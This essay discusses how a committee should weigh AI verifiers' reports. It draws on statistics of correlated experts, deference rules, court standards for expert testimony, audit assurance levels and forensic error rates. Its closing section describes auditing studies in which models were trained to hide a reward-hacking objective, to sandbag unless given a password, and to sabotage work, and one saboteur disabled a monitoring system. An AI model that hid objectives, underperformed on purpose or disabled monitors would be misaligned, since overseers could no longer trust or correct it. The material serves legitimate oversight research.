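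There is a simple formula for experts who give numerical estimates. Suppose *n* equally precise experts each estimate the same quantity with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the error in their average is:

σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The average of *k* independent experts would have an error variance of σ²/*k*. If we set the two equal, we get the number of independent experts to which the group is equivalent:

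*k* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

This result comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, who call the upper bounds "remarkably low". As *n* grows, *k* approaches 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of experts is ever worth more than two independent ones:

| Number of verifiers | Worth at *r* = 0.2 | Worth at *r* = 0.5 | Worth at *r* = 0.8 |
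|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

The formula applies to estimates such as how long a task a model can complete. It is only a rough guide for findings of "fault" or "no fault". *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) reports the more general result that a group of dependent experts is worth an equal or smaller number of independent ones. One can calculate that number exactly in some cases and only put bounds on it in others.

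In many fields, experts' opinions are strongly correlated. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. They also describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many advertising pages the magazine would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. These figures should not be used directly as *r* in the formula, because they measure how closely experts' opinions agree, and experts who are all correct also agree. But they show that agreement is common enough for a committee to ask what caused it.

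Broomell and Budescu list shared data, similar methods and similar training among the reasons experts' opinions correlate. In their model, each expert forms an opinion by weighting several pieces of information, and the correlation between those pieces is central to how closely experts agree. Two experts may weight the evidence quite differently and still reach the same opinion when each piece supports the same conclusion.

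AI verifiers can share errors through their tests, their data and their access. Two teams that use the same published scenarios will both miss any fault those scenarios never provoke, and if they read transcripts selected by the developer, they will both miss whatever the selection left out. If the developer does not let anyone read the model's reasoning, every team has the same blind spot, however good its methods are. A model that recognises one team's tests may also recognise another's. If four teams examined a model and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, together they would provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent teams.

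A committee that can choose a second verifier should therefore care about difference as well as quality. Broomell and Budescu describe a formula by the psychologist Hogarth for the *validity* of a group's average opinion, meaning its correlation with the truth:

validity of the average = √*n* × *v* / √[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Here *v* is the average validity of the individual experts and *r* is the correlation between their opinions. Suppose the first verifier has a validity of 0.6. Adding an equally valid one whose opinions correlate at 0.8 with the first's gives a pair with a validity of 0.63. Adding a weaker one instead, with a validity of 0.5 but a correlation of only 0.2, gives a pair with a validity of 0.71. So a firm that analyses a model's internal workings might be worth adding to a team that reads transcripts, even if the firm is less reliable on its own.

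### When the verifier states a probability

So far the verifier has reported either a fault or no fault. A more careful verifier might write "there is a 20% chance of a serious hidden fault". A committee could calculate a likelihood ratio for that statement too, but philosophers have asked whether the committee could simply adopt 20% as its own probability.

The best-known rule, *Reflection*, requires exactly this. If you learn that the expert's probabilities are such and such, you should make them your own. In symbols, if π stands for your probabilities, *P* for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ for one particular set of probabilities, then:

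π(· | *P* = ρ) = ρ

For a single claim, this amounts to treating the expert as calibrated and assuming that you have nothing to add.

The Reflection rule fails for an expert who doubts their own reliability. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts *modest*, meaning they are not certain that their own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. Suppose a committee wants to defer to whichever of two teams is better informed, and Team A is 80% confident that it is that team. On the assumption that Team A is better informed, the committee must be 100% certain that it is. But Reflection requires the committee to adopt all of Team A's opinions on that assumption, including the 80%. The committee cannot do both, so it cannot follow Reflection at all if it thinks the better-informed team may be unsure of itself.

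This would be a bad result for AI verification. An honest team will often doubt its own method where the field has not settled on one. If deference required Reflection, a committee could defer only to verifiers without such doubts.

Some philosophers repair the rule by asking what the experts would think if they learned that they were the experts, a version known as *New Reflection*. Team A would then raise its 80% to 100%, and the contradiction would disappear. But Dorst and colleagues show that experts who are always wrong can satisfy the repaired rule. Suppose a verifier puts the probability of a fault at 20% whenever there is one and at 80% whenever there is none. If the verifier and the committee were both told that the expert's probability is 20%, both could work out that there is a fault, so the rule is satisfied. Yet a committee that acted on the verifier's stated probabilities would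 release the faulty models and hold back the sound ones.

Dorst and colleagues propose to start from decisions instead. You defer to an expert if, for any decision you might face, you would rather have it made with the expert's probabilities than with your own. The expert supplies only the probabilities, and you keep your own view of how good or bad each outcome would be. They prove that this is equivalent to a rule that they call *Total Trust*. For any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*:

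your estimate of *X*, given that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, is at least *t*

If you learn that the expert's estimate is high, yours must be high as well, but the two don't have to be equal. This condition holds exactly when you expect the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own by every reasonable measure.

One of their examples can be applied to a committee. Suppose the members think a model is as likely to be faulty as sound. They know the verifier will put the probability of a fault at 90% if there is one and at 20% if there is none. The verifier is unsure which of these cases it is in, and so is modest in the sense above. Releasing a sound model is worth +1 to the committee, releasing a faulty one −3, and holding the model back 0.

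If the committee decides on its own, releasing the model has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1, so it holds the model back and gets 0. Suppose it instead follows the verifier's probabilities. If the verifier gives a 90% probability that the model is unsound, releasing it has an expected value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.6, so the committee holds it back and gets 0. If the verifier gives 20%, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = +0.2, so the committee releases the model, which is in fact sound, and gets 1. Before it knows which number the verifier will give, the committee can expect 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is better than the 0 it gets by deciding on its own.

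But the committee should adjust the number rather than copy it. It knows that the verifier says 90% only when there is a fault and 20% only when there is none, so after hearing either number it should be certain whether there is a fault. The verifier's probabilities are a better basis for decisions than the committee's original 50%, and the conclusions the committee draws from them are better still. A committee will never learn the truth so completely from a real verifier's numbers, but its conclusions can still be better than the verifier's probabilities, and those probabilities better than its original estimate. It can therefore regard a verifier as superior to itself on every question about a model and still have good reason to adjust what the verifier says.

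The verifier who says 90% but is right only 70% of the time does not deserve Total Trust, because on hearing "at least 90%" a committee should be only 70% confident. Suppose the committee would withdraw a model already in use only if a fault were more than 80% likely. If it acted on the verifier's number, it would withdraw models that by its own standard it should keep. A committee that knows the verifier's record can still correct the number and weigh it as evidence, but it should not let the verifier make the decision.

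Dorst and colleagues also consider deferring to an expert on only some questions, as when people trust a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. For this limited deference, Reflection is stricter than their decision-based rule, even when the expert has no self-doubt.

### The objection that the inputs are guesses

Critics can fairly ask where a committee would get the numbers for this arithmetic. The committee may never have seen this verifier examine a model with a known hidden fault, and nobody can look up how many new models have one. A figure like 2.8% is less exact than it looks, because it comes from a chosen prior and a guessed detection rate. A committee under pressure to release a model could also choose inputs that give the answer it wants.

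Defenders reply that a committee makes these guesses whether or not it writes them down. If the members release a model because of a clean report, they are assuming that the verifier would probably have found a fault if there were one. Other people can at least challenge a written guess. Writing down the numbers before opening the report also makes it harder to choose them to suit a conclusion.

Written guesses also show which of them matters. The table changes one input of the original example at a time:

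| Inputs | Chance of a fault after a clean report | Chance of a fault after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 2.8% | 62.5% |
| **Prior of 2%** | 0.5% | 23.4% |
| **Prior of 30%** | 10.1% | 86.5% |
| **Detection rate of 30%** | 7.6% | 40.0% |
| **Detection rate of 95%** | 0.6% | 67.9% |
| **False-alarm rate of 1%** | 2.7% | 89.3% |
| **False-alarm rate of 20%** | 3.4% | 29.4% |

A committee with a clean report can stop arguing about the false-alarm rate, since even a change from 1% to 20% hardly affects the result. It should spend its hour with the verifier on what the tests would have missed. After an alarm, the false-alarm rate is one of the most important numbers, and the committee should ask how often the verifier has reported faults that didn't exist. The committee also has to decide how wide a range of guesses to allow and how low the final probability must be for a release.

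Working out probabilities on paper is also safer than relying on instinct. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, accept that probabilities can in principle describe uncertainty about legal evidence. But they warn that even when people agree on the probabilities, handling them correctly is "by no means obvious or intuitive". A committee that agreed on every input in the example could still wrongly believe that an alarm was 95% certain to be right.

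The reply answers some forms of the objection better than others. If the members disagree about whether the detection rate is 70% or 80%, they can ignore the disagreement, because a clean report leaves the chance of a fault between 2% and 4% either way. But if they have no evidence about how often the verifier catches a model that hides its faults, they cannot rule out a detection rate of 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. At that rate a clean report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability of a fault stays at 10%. Members who lowered it to 2.8% would be relying on their own guess about the verifier, and a sceptic could reasonably ask them for evidence that can be checked.

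## The case for relying only on what can be checked

A sceptic can argue that every report should be judged only by evidence that can be checked. The expert's word is redundant if the method and data support the finding, and it can't make up for them if they don't.

In the notation of probability, let D stand for everything the verifier did and saw, F for a serious hidden fault and R for the verifier's report. The sceptic's claim is then:

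P(F | D, R) = P(F | D)

Once someone knows the data D, the verifier's report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change their beliefs. This holds for a reader who can learn as much from the data as the verifier did. The main dispute is whether it holds for a committee.

### The say-so principle in court

American federal courts have the most developed rules of this kind, because a litigant can pay an expert to tell jurors something they have no means of assessing. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that an anti-nausea drug had caused their sons' birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to examine an expert's method before the jury hears the opinion, and suggested several things to consider:

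- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so
- whether other specialists have reviewed it and a journal has published it
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards control how people apply it
- whether specialists generally accept it

General acceptance had been the main test, which let the members of a field vouch for their own methods. *Daubert* made it only one of several considerations.

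*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) concerned experts whose conclusion went well beyond their data. Robert Joiner, an electrician, blamed his lung cancer on industrial chemicals, PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed a different cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses. The Supreme Court held that judges need not admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert", meaning the expert's say-so.

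A verifier's report can have the same gap between observation and finding. A committee that confirmed all 400 test runs would still have only the verifier's word that they support the finding "the model does not evade monitoring".

Courts allow experts to rely on experience. Under the official notes to Federal Rule of Evidence 702, witnesses who do so must explain how their experience leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and how they applied it to the facts. Since December 2023 the rule has also stated explicitly that the party offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and reflects a reliable application of them. A committee that copied this rule would ask the developer to show that a clean report is reliable, without requiring doubters to show that it is wrong.

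In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) considered forensic methods in which examiners decide by eye whether two fingerprints or bullets match. It argued that only measured error rates can establish that such a method is valid, and that experience and professional certification are no substitute. Researchers measure these rates by having examiners judge samples whose true source the researchers know. The Justice Department declined to adopt PCAST's recommendations on what evidence courts should admit.

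A judge following *Joiner* checks whether the expert has shown how the data lead to the opinion. PCAST would accept examiners who cannot fully explain their judgements, provided that researchers have measured how often such judgements are right.

Courts keep weak testimony from jurors partly because jurors may give it too much weight, whereas a committee could hear it and discount it. But a developer often has a say in who examines its models, much as a litigant chooses its experts, so there is a similar reason to be suspicious of the examiners' findings.

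### What the AI Assurance Levels allow an outsider to conclude

Brundage and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI companies. They want auditors to verify safety claims against non-public information, and they grade each audit by how much the auditors still had to take on trust. The four grades are called AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | What the auditors get | What an outsider may conclude | What remains on trust |
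|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1 (limited)** | Weeks to a few months with several versions of a model, and some internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Most of what the company says about itself |
| **AAL-2 (moderate)** | Months or more, with log samples, staff interviews and the power to remove safeguards | In the areas sampled, the company did what it said it did | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditors |
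| **AAL-3 (high)** | Years of access to all models, training data and safety decisions | There were no major secret training runs, and most concealment would have come to light | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| **AAL-4 (very high)** | Continuous access, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company is complying, even if it has tried to cheat | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks |

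The three-week report in the hypothetical case would probably reach only AAL-1. At that level, Brundage and colleagues would let the verifier say that three weeks of testing through an outside interface found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability. They warn that such an audit cannot detect abilities that only sophisticated methods can bring out, and they leave the search for *sandbagging*, a model's deliberate underperformance on tests, to AAL-2. A committee can therefore see, without any skill in testing models, that this verifier's access could not support a claim of "no serious hidden misbehaviour".

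The levels also guard against *abstraction errors*, in which a finding is correct about the thing examined but misleading about the company. An auditor may find the public version of a model well controlled while employees use a riskier version with wider permissions. The assembled system may also be unsafe even if each component passes its own test. At AAL-2, auditors confirm that the model they tested is the one the company has deployed.

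Brundage and colleagues estimated very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible during 2027 if investment began soon.

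A higher level mainly lets the auditor rely less on the company's word. Someone who reads an AAL-3 conclusion has not seen the logs, so they still rely on the auditor's word. The proposal reduces this reliance too, by letting an oversight body inspect AAL-3 audits and by using several independently selected teams at AAL-4, but the reader also has to trust these experts.

### Checkers who need checking

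That dependence is the basis of the oldest objection to the sceptical view. A committee that receives raw transcripts needs an expert to interpret them. A strict sceptic must then ask for the data behind that expert's interpretation, and the committee needs another expert to read those data. Hardwig's argument implies that a layperson could never reach the end of this regress, so the committee has to believe someone at some point.

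Experts also depend on one another, as Hardwig's physicists did, and government oversight doesn't remove the problem. Nguyen points out in *Transparency is Surveillance* that if expert regulators really use their expertise, the public cannot follow their decisions and must choose whether to trust the regulators.

### Reasons that outsiders cannot follow

Nguyen also argues that demands for checking can make experts worse at their work, because many of an expert's reasons are unavailable to outsiders. A skilled paediatrician may see at a glance that a baby is seriously ill, from a combination of skin tone, movement and eye contact that she could not fully put into words. If she must justify herself to people without her training, she will feel pressure to use reasons they can follow.

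Onora O'Neill warned in her 2002 Reith Lectures that experts under this pressure would invent reasons to give the public. Nguyen considers this the mildest outcome, since the experts would still act on their real reasons. Stricter oversight can limit them to actions they can defend in public, and in the worst case they adopt the public measure as their own goal. For example, the US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would appear to be failing by that measure.

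Something similar could happen to a verifier. Suppose she reads transcripts for a week and senses that the model becomes oddly careful whenever someone mentions a monitor. If the committee gives weight only to results that others can count and reproduce, she has reason to drop the hunch and run another thousand scripted tests. But if the model recognises those tests, the committee will learn almost nothing from the extra runs.

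This is a strong objection to making verifiers justify every step to a board, but a weaker one to inspection by other verifiers, who have the training to understand the hunch. Nguyen is mainly concerned with oversight by non-experts and accepts aggressive scrutiny where the stakes are high and there is good reason to suspect corruption. Nguyen also defends transparency in cases such as COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Its developers had to choose between different ideas of fairness, a subject on which machine-learning experts have no special authority.

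Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, goes further and denies that scientists have any basic duty to be transparent, open, sincere or honest. He worries that people with a mistaken picture of how science works may lose trust in sound results if they see real scientific practice. His main case is climate science. After someone published private emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, many readers thought the researchers had suppressed data and unwelcome papers. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, describes the researchers' behaviour as normal scientific practice that the public did not understand.

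A verifier's raw records could mislead a committee in the same way. They would contain crashed runs, abandoned prompts and arguments about scoring. A board member who found 30 discarded runs might wrongly suspect manipulation.

Other philosophers have rejected John's conclusion, including Figdor (2023) in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* and Kelsall in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*. Moore (2018) compares John's position to a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors said they would not tell patients they had cancer. He suggests that experts who withhold information for the audience's own good show that they do not trust the audience.

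John's argument is particularly weak when the audience is a committee, because the committee has to decide how much trust the verifier deserves and cannot do so if the verifier hides whatever might lower that trust. John does keep one rule, that scientists should not engage in "wishful speaking", but a committee that sees only the report cannot tell whether the verifier followed even this rule. The example of the discarded runs supports having someone explain the records more than it supports withholding them.

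### Experts with interests of their own

In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero gives the sceptic some support. He considers cases where both the expert and the layperson know that the expert knows far more, and where their interests differ enough to give some reason for doubt. He argues that in these cases the layperson is not justified by default in believing the expert's word alone, and must first learn something about the expert's honesty and reliability. A verifier who hopes for access to the developer's next model is an expert of this kind.

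But Guerrero is almost as doubtful about what laypeople can check. A coach can teach a witness to answer every objection with confidence. Learning about a conflict of interest helps little when every available expert has the same one. Track records often don't exist, or only specialists can interpret them, and credentials are weak evidence of sincerity. A committee that insists on checking claims itself may end up examining material prepared by an expert with a stake in the outcome.

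One of his institutional remedies is a public database of experts' records, from which a court or government body could draw suitable experts at random so that nobody could pick a favourable one. Another is to give experts a stake in being right. Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers would fail when the date changed, and officials responsible for preventing this at China Southern Airlines were to be in the air at midnight. Their presence on board gave passengers evidence of their confidence that a technical report could not. Random selection would help an AI committee less while the field is small, because most of the experts it could draw would depend on the same few companies for access.

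Verifiers also face a practical limit on how much they can publish. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may contain dangerous information. Published scenarios for catching deception may enter the training data of later models, which could then recognise them, making future tests less reliable. Brundage and colleagues want to keep some tests secret even from the company under audit, so that it cannot train its model to pass them.

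### Checking by sample, by a second expert or in confidence

The sceptic can answer many of these objections by no longer requiring the committee to inspect everything itself. Suppose a verifier reports 400 clean test runs, and a second expert picks 60 of them at random and scores them again. If the verifier had misjudged 20 of the 400, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one of the mistakes, but if the verifier had misjudged only four, the chance would be 48%. A small sample is therefore likely to reveal widespread errors but can easily miss a few important ones.

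The second expert should choose which runs to check after the verifier has finished, so that the verifier has a reason to be careful with every run. Sampling tests only the records. It can't show whether the 400 scenarios would have provoked the misbehaviour, so the second expert should also try some scenarios of their own.

A second expert does not end the regress, since the committee must believe that person too. But the first verifier's carelessness or dishonesty can then mislead the committee only if the second expert misses it or joins in. The regress would make checking useless only if the committee needed certainty. Laypeople can also choose where their chain of trust starts. Nguyen describes the philosopher Philip Kitcher's idea of tracing trust through neighbouring fields. I can see that bridges stay up, so I trust the engineers who build them. Those engineers trust materials scientists,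 who trust certain physicists. Watson similarly advises laypeople to calibrate their trust through experts in related fields. A board that knows a security engineer with a good record of stopping attacks could ask whose tests of AI models that engineer relies on.

Verifiers can inspect confidentially much of the material that they cannot publish. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", whose members can read the other company's secrets but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI audits, such as letting part of the team read sensitive records on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The board would receive the full report and the public a redacted one. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count the refusal against it.

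Technical protection is less mature. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a system that lets an outsider evaluate a model while keeping both the model and the tests secret, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

### What remains of the view

The strict version of the view, that an expert's word never has any weight, fails once the committee stops inspecting everything itself. The committee would have to ignore a verifier who was right in 95 of 100 fair tests whenever that verifier could not explain a judgement. The equation at the start of this section does not require this, because it applies to a reader who knows and understands everything in D. For a committee that cannot read the data, the expert's report is evidence of what the data contain.

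In the version of the argument that survives, that evidence deserves weight only if someone independent of the verifier has had a real chance to discover that the finding was wrong. The committee need not check the finding itself. The independent person could follow the steps from the data to the finding, as *Joiner* suggests, or test the verifier on cases with known answers, as PCAST proposed. Under the second method, the paediatrician's judgement could still count as evidence, because she would not have to explain what she saw.

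Under this condition, the committee should ask the verifier to explain more when a report is clean than when it raises an alarm. If a verifier says only that something about the model seems wrong, another team can investigate, so the hunch is useful even before anyone has confirmed it. An unexplained clean report gives another team no particular place to look. The developer also has the least reason to question a report when it is reassuring.

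Claims that an AI system has no hidden misbehaviour are hard to check. Specialists have no settled method for ruling it out, so a second expert might follow every step of the reasoning and still not know whether the conclusion was sound. The verifier's track record therefore matters more, and it can exist only if someone has tested the verifier on models whose faults were already known.

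## Whether a verifier's accuracy can be measured

In a *blind test*, experts judge cases whose answers only the organisers know. PCAST wanted forensic scientists to measure their error rates this way. They can do this on a large scale because they can make the cases themselves, for example from the prints of known fingers.

### Error rates in forensic science

The FBI Laboratory and the research company Noblis published the first large study of this kind in 2011. The researchers chose difficult pairs of prints, and 169 fingerprint examiners each compared about 100 of them. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different fingers, and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same finger.

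About seven months later, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 of these examiners 25 pairs each that they had already judged, without telling them so (*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, 2012). The examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed answers became "inconclusive". So an expert who sees the same evidence twice may reach a different conclusion about one time in ten.

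No two examiners in the 2011 study declared the same false match, and none of the four false matches in the retest data was repeated. But 85% of the examiners wrongly ruled out at least one true match, and different examiners often made the same mistake. On the retest, examiners repeated 30% of these mistakes. If AI verifiers err in the same way, a second team will expose most false alarms but will miss some of the faults that the first team missed.

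An average error rate can also hide large differences between experts. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. For bullets, the estimated false-positive rate was 0.656% (95% confidence interval 0.305% to 1.42%) and the estimated false-negative rate was 2.87%. A small number of examiners made most of the errors. A committee that knows only a profession's average doesn't know whether its own verifier is one of the few who make most of the errors.

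Experts' own estimates of how often they are wrong cannot replace a test. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes an earlier survey of 183 forensic examiners from several disciplines. Some said that a false positive was impossible, while others put the rate in some disciplines as high as one in two. When asked, 79% could not name a source for their estimates.

### How to count an inconclusive answer

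Examiners may also decline to reach a conclusion, and the measured error rate depends heavily on what researchers do with these answers. In the firearms study by Monson and colleagues, known as Ames II, well over 40% of the answers were inconclusive, according to the critique *A call for open science in forensics*. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs of bullets from different guns, wrongly declare 5 matches, correctly rule out 545 and call 450 inconclusive:

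| Treatment of the 450 inconclusive answers | Error rate |
|---|---|
| **Count them as not wrong** | 5 / 1,000 = 0.5% |
| **Leave them out** | 5 / 550 = 0.9% |
| **Count them as wrong** | 455 / 1,000 = 45.5% |

A dispute about handwriting examiners concerned the choice between the first two rows. In 3,713 judgements of pairs of samples by different writers, the examiners wrongly attributed both samples to the same person 114 times, a false-positive rate of 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that this total includes inconclusive answers and so in effect counts them as correct. Without them the rate is 114 out of 3,166, or 3.6%. He also objected that the researchers had not counted wrong answers as errors when the examiner said "probably". Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had published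 both rates, and that examiners say "probably" in real cases to convey a weaker conclusion.

Other researchers argue that inconclusive answers are informative. *Blind testing in firearms* compares them to the detection limit of a chemical test, below which a laboratory cannot tell whether a substance is present. In a study of 228 firearms examiners, *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* found that definite conclusions were rarely wrong. Examiners gave inconclusive answers more often when the cartridge cases came from different guns, so an inconclusive answer was some evidence against a match. But because examiners gave many inconclusive answers, they identified far fewer of the true matches and true differences than their low error rate suggests.

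AI verifiers can avoid errors in the same way. "We found no evidence of deception in the time available" is almost never false, even when the model is deceptive. A useful test would therefore record how often the verifier reports "fault", "no fault" and "undecided" for faulty models and for sound ones. If a verifier is undecided about 40% of faulty models and 20% of sound ones, an undecided report doubles the odds of a fault. A committee that initially put the probability of a fault at 10% should then raise it to about 18%.

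### Cooke's classical model

Many findings, such as how long a task a model can complete, are estimates rather than yes-or-no answers. Roger Cooke's *classical model*, from around 1990, measures how well experts estimate and weights their opinions accordingly.

Analysts begin by asking experts *seed questions*, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn but the experts don't know. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used past changes in food prices as seed questions for experts who were to predict future changes. For each question, the expert typically gives a median and two outer values, one that the expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below and one that the expert thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The outer values form a 90% range.

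The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for 10 questions, and only 5 of the ranges contain the true answer. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly about 0.2% of the time, so this expert is almost certainly overconfident.

The full score also uses the median. The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If *pᵢ* stands for these expected shares, *sᵢ* for the shares the analysts observe and *n* for the number of questions, the mismatch is:

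*D* = Σ *sᵢ* × ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

The calibration score is then approximately the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2*nD*.

An expert could do well on this score by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke added an *information score* that rewards narrow ones. If a 90% range covers a share *r* of the values that anyone considers plausible, and everything is symmetrical, the score is:

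0.9 × ln(0.9 / *r*) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / (1 − *r*))

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Suppose Expert A gives ranges that cover 40% of the plausible values, and Expert B gives ranges that cover 10%:

| | Answers below the range | In its lower half | In its upper half | Above the range | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
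| **Expert A** | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 94% |
| **Expert B** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.014 | 1.76 | 6% |

Expert B sounds more precise but gets little weight because the precision was unjustified. Analysts can also set a minimum calibration score. The review *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) explains that experts below it get no weight. With a minimum of 0.05, only Expert A would get any weight.

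The simplest alternative is to give every expert the same weight. Cooke and Louis Goossens compared the two methods in 45 studies, and Cooke's weights did better in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and Goossens judged the results with Cooke's own formula, and on the same questions they had used to set the weights. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the weights would do better on new questions.

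In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke published a fairer comparison of 33 later studies. They set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Cooke's weights still did better than equal weighting in 26 studies on a measure that combines calibration and information, because they produced narrower ranges. Equal weighting was better on calibration alone.

Critics also doubt that a short test can show which experts are better calibrated. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the right answer only 80% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least 9 right on a ten-question test. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's calculation that analysts would need 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. Related questions make the problem worse, since an expert who misjudges the price of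 butter will probably misjudge the price of cheese. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for related questions.

Ten questions can still detect an expert who is as bad as Expert B, and this may be the method's main benefit. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested the method on language models instead of human experts. Equal weighting was competitive when all the models were good but fragile when some were unreliable, and the seed questions could identify the unreliable ones.

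A committee could test AI verifiers with little effort by asking them to state, before each experiment, a 90% range for how often the model will refuse a request or finish a task. A few dozen such predictions would reveal serious overconfidence. They would not show whether a verifier can find a hidden fault, which can only be tested by deliberately hiding one.

### Blind tests of AI auditors

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not.

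Three of the four teams found the fault, a detection rate of 75%, but with so few teams the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99% (a 95% confidence interval). All four teams examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how often they would find other faults. The test included no sound model, so it could not measure false alarms.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe how one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed. One of them, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model unless its input contained a password. Some of the harmless models had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to tempt the auditors into a false alarm. The auditing team spent 160 person-hours on the models, and then another 80 in a second phase in which it could also retrain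 them. For each model it stated how likely sandbagging was:

| Model | Truth | Probability after phase one | Probability after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baobab** | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| **Cedar** | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| **Maple** | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| **Oak** | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| **Yew** | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

After phase one, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They wrote that they were confident "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". After phase two, they had classified two correctly.

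The stated probabilities also let us check calibration. In phase one, the auditors gave four models a probability above 90%, and only one of the four was sandbagging. The *Brier score*, a common measure of such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better. The auditors scored 0.63 and then 0.45. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for a harmless one. A committee that wants honest probabilities should therefore avoid rewarding verifiers for passing a threshold.

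This result describes one team working with limited time. Retraining a model on a single correct answer revealed Cedar's hidden ability, and later analysis showed that the same method would have exposed Oak, but the auditors ran out of time before trying it on the relevant task. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested too few models to estimate a detection rate.

Anthropic's auditors did much better on an easier test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the models from the agent's reports and transcripts. He classified all five correctly and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur.

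The agent's summary and scores pointed to only one of the three. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but it was hard to find among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. A committee that reads only the summary of an automated audit could miss what the researcher found.

This test was easier because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. One disabled an entire monitoring system when the agent asked it to fix a memory error. With only three saboteurs, even a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%. The test also included only two harmless models, which provide almost no information about the rate of false alarms.

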